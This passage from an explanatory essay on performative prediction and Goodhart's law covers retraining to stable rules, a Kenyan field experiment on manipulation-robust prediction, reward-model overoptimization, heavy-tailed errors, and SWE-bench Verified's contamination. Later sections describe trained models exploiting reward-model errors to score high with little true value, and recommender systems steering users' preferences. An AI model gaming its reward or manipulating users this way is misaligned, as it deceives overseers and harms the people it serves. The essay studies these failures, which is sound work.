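Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which retraining fails because just one of these conditions doesn't hold. A stable rule may not exist at all. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails.

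Neural networks usually fail the condition on curvature, because their error has many hills and valleys as their parameters vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this condition but makes a stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model. To find out whether a real population meets any of these conditions, a developer needs data from after the model was put into use.

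### Why a stable rule can be a bad one

A rule is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges a customer more when it forecasts that she will default, which makes her more likely to default. With invented numbers, suppose the bank charges a high interest rate to any group with a forecast default rate of 15% or more. In one group, 8% of borrowers default at the low interest rate and 22% at the high one.

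Forecasts of 8% and 22% both come true. If the bank starts with a forecast of 16%, it charges the high rate, sees 22% of borrowers default, raises its forecast to 22% and keeps it there. Each year's default rate matches the forecast, and the records don't show how the same people would have fared at the low rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason.

The college in Frankel and Kartik's scholarship example also reached a stable rule when its weight on test scores settled at 0.68, although 0.59 would have been more accurate. The difference was small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the parameters of a stable rule and of the most accurate rule differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the error can change per unit of change in the data. If people respond weakly, a stable rule is nearly the most accurate one. This result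 doesn't cover the bank, because its interest rate jumps at 15%.

The most accurate rule can have drawbacks. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a group has a 70% chance of some outcome if the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a percentage point.

| Rule | Forecast | What happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
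| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Most accurate | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The second rule exaggerates by ten points, yet its average error is lower because the exaggeration makes people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A video platform can predict clicks better by finding out what viewers like, or by moving them towards tastes that are easy to predict. Nobody can tell from its error figures alone which it has done.

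### A field experiment in Kenya

Lucas proposed modelling the choices behind a relationship instead of waiting for it to fail. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) applied this approach to prediction rules. They estimated how hard it is for people to change each behaviour, then chose the rule that would fit best once people had responded to it.

They first compared their method with retraining in a simulation chosen to show how retraining can fail. One of the three inputs predicts the outcome well but is very easy to manipulate.

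| Rule | Error if nobody responds | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Anticipates the response | 9.2 | 1.94 |

Retraining on the data from every earlier round nearly reaches the best rule here, but only after a thousand public announcements, the first few of which lead to terrible decisions. If each round uses only the latest data, the rule alternates between high and low weights on the easy input and never settles. The best rule also looks about 34 times worse than the standard one on the original data, so a developer who tested it in the usual way would reject it.

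Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi for the field experiment. Lenders in Kenya often decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred about them.

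In some weeks the app paid nothing for any particular behaviour, which showed people's ordinary habits. In other weeks it paid for one behaviour chosen at random, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Texts were very easy to manipulate. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 24 more a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only about 0.5. The 10% of participants who were best at gaming found it at least 2.5 times as easy as the worst 10% did.

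Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a particular group, such as high earners. It judged some people by a standard rule and others by a robust rule, which accounted for manipulation. Only some people saw the formula. The standard rule for income put a large negative weight on texts sent, which were easy to change. The robust rule cut that weight by almost three quarters but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to change.

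The table combines the results for income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The error is the typical gap between the payment people received under the rule and the payment they would have received if the rule had been correct about them.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

Björkegren and colleagues estimate that openness reduces performance by about 8%, based on comparing the robust rule when published with the standard rule when secret. That is the right comparison for a lender deciding whether to replace a secret standard rule with a published robust one. It doesn't measure how much worse the robust rule performs when published than when secret.

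The experiment supports the approach, but the figures are rough. The two published rules are based on 252 and 216 weekly observations. For the income task, the changes in calls and texts among people who saw the standard formula were too noisy to distinguish from no change. The researchers' model also predicted a cost of openness of at most $0.15, about half of the $0.31 they measured. Even without manipulation, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the app could not reliably identify who was well off. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, now titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

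Few organisations could run an experiment like this before adopting a rule, but asking people to predict the response may be a partial substitute. The researchers had 177 people, from economists to online survey workers, guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The manipulation costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although the group overestimated how easy manipulation was.

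### When the trained model moves

A reward model can go wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it, because training favours answers that the base model seldom gave and people therefore seldom rated. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shift in the data, so a reward model that is accurate on the answers it was fitted to may still be a bad guide for training.

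Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, fitted smaller reward models to its judgments, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. To measure how far the answers had moved from the base model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so d works like an ordinary distance.

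If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true reward is

d(α − βd)

If the developer trains the model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, it is

d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With made-up values of 1 for α and ¼ for β in the first formula, keeping the best of 6 answers raises the true reward by 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 with about 150 answers. With about 22,000 it is back to 0.75, although the smaller reward model's score is higher than ever.

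The fall was milder with larger reward models and more training data. The experiment used models from 2022, and we can infer little about current ones from its constants. The large reward model is also a learned objective, so the curves show how one learned objective departs from another, not how it departs from people's actual judgment.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a system has to cross, where they could write down the true reward exactly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong, but it shows that an imperfect reward needn't lead to a fall. They also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall.

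### Why the goal levels off, falls or keeps rising

The effect of strict selection depends largely on how common very large errors are, as it did for the top-scoring schools earlier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens to the goal when the error is independent of it. Suppose one answer has a true value of 1 and another 0, and a developer keeps only answers that score above a cutoff. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to pass under three illustrative kinds of error.

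| Cutoff | Bell-curve errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With bell-curve errors, very large errors are so rare that an answer needs quality to pass a high cutoff, so the goal's average keeps rising as the cutoff rises. With exponential errors, a higher cutoff removes good and bad answers in the same proportion, so the average levels off. With power-law errors, very large errors are common enough that, as the cutoff rises, a difference of 1 in quality soon has little effect on whether an answer passes. If the goal has a maximum, its average rises at first, then falls back to its level without selection.

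When the goal itself can take enormous values, a score remains an excellent guide if enormous errors are rarer than enormous successes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They keep two older labels, "weak" for a goal that stays below its maximum and "strong" for a goal that falls to its minimum, and add a third, "benign". In the benign case, the correlation between score and goal vanishes among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. They show that this happens when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, even if the two are correlated. A vanishing correlation therefore doesn't prove that further selection is useless.

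In their example of the strong case, large errors are most likely when the goal is low, so stricter selection drives the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster in this example if large errors are rarer, because a very high score is then even stronger evidence of low quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved that the goal can become infinitely bad if the error depends on it in the wrong way.

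A KL penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that some trained models then get a very high score and a small penalty but have little true value. For example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 60,000 to an answer that the base model produces once in a trillion times. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by 60 while its KL distance from the base model is only about 0.02.

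All these results assume known distributions and describe the limit of extreme selection. A developer would have to estimate how common very large errors are from samples that contain few of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend more research on this.

A trained model's outputs can also end up in the next model's training data. Researchers worry about model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lose some of the original range of writing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a proof that retraining settles if the share of generated data is small enough, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) obtains related results for language models. A model that has settled can still be poor, as with the bank's forecast of 22%.

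### A benchmark that lost its value

Developers also use a learned relationship when they judge a model by its benchmark score, because they assume that models with higher scores will do better at real work. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check their fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

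These flaws probably matter more as models improve. Faulty tests in 10% of the problems would hardly affect a comparison between a model that solves 20% of all the problems and one that solves 40%. Once the best models solve nearly all the problems with sound tests, the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from the faulty ones. Some faulty tests reject correct answers that differ from the original solution. A model that has seen that solution may pass them, so a slightly higher score could be a sign of memorisation.

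The case resembles the one in Texarkana, where contractors taught the answers to the final test, except that a model can pick up answers from public text without anyone intending it. The case is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than it seems, because the tests would have been faulty even if nobody had treated the benchmark as a target.

### Values inferred from present choices

People find it hard to write down everything they value, so developers may want an AI system to infer people's values from their choices. But choices depend on institutions as well as values. Suppose nearly every family in a city pays for private tutoring because universities admit only the top tenth of exam candidates. A system that studied their spending would conclude that parents value tutoring, and might help to supply more of it. Yet every family might prefer a city where nobody bought tutoring. No family could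 bring that about on its own, so their spending would not reveal this preference. If the system then changed how universities select students, the old spending data would be weak evidence of what parents wanted.

An AI system that can influence people's tastes also undermines Lucas's assumption that tastes stay fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose preferences drift towards whatever she has already seen. They generated 100,000 versions of the system and chose the one that scored best on a measure that underestimated this drift.

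| Version chosen by | Score on the measure | Score on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | 61,099 | 986 |
| The goal | 56,539 | 56,539 |

The measure and the goal correlated at 0.8 across all versions, but the version with the highest measured score achieved less than 2% of what was possible on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for the goal also compares each recommendation with the user's current taste, so it counts her as satisfied even if the system has changed what she likes.

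In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that training methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing users in ways the users wouldn't want. They compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when preferences can change, such as judging it by a person's original or later preferences. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

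The claim that values inferred from people's current choices would mislead an AI system after it had changed their institutions has the least direct support in this section. The Kenyan experiment measured how people respond to a published rule, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a reward model fails outside its data, but the claim about institutions rests on an analogy with the Lucas critique. The tutoring example shows that this could happen, but not how often. A government could gather better evidence by changing admissions in one city first and asking families afterwards which system they preferred, though their answers might depend on which system they had lived with longer.
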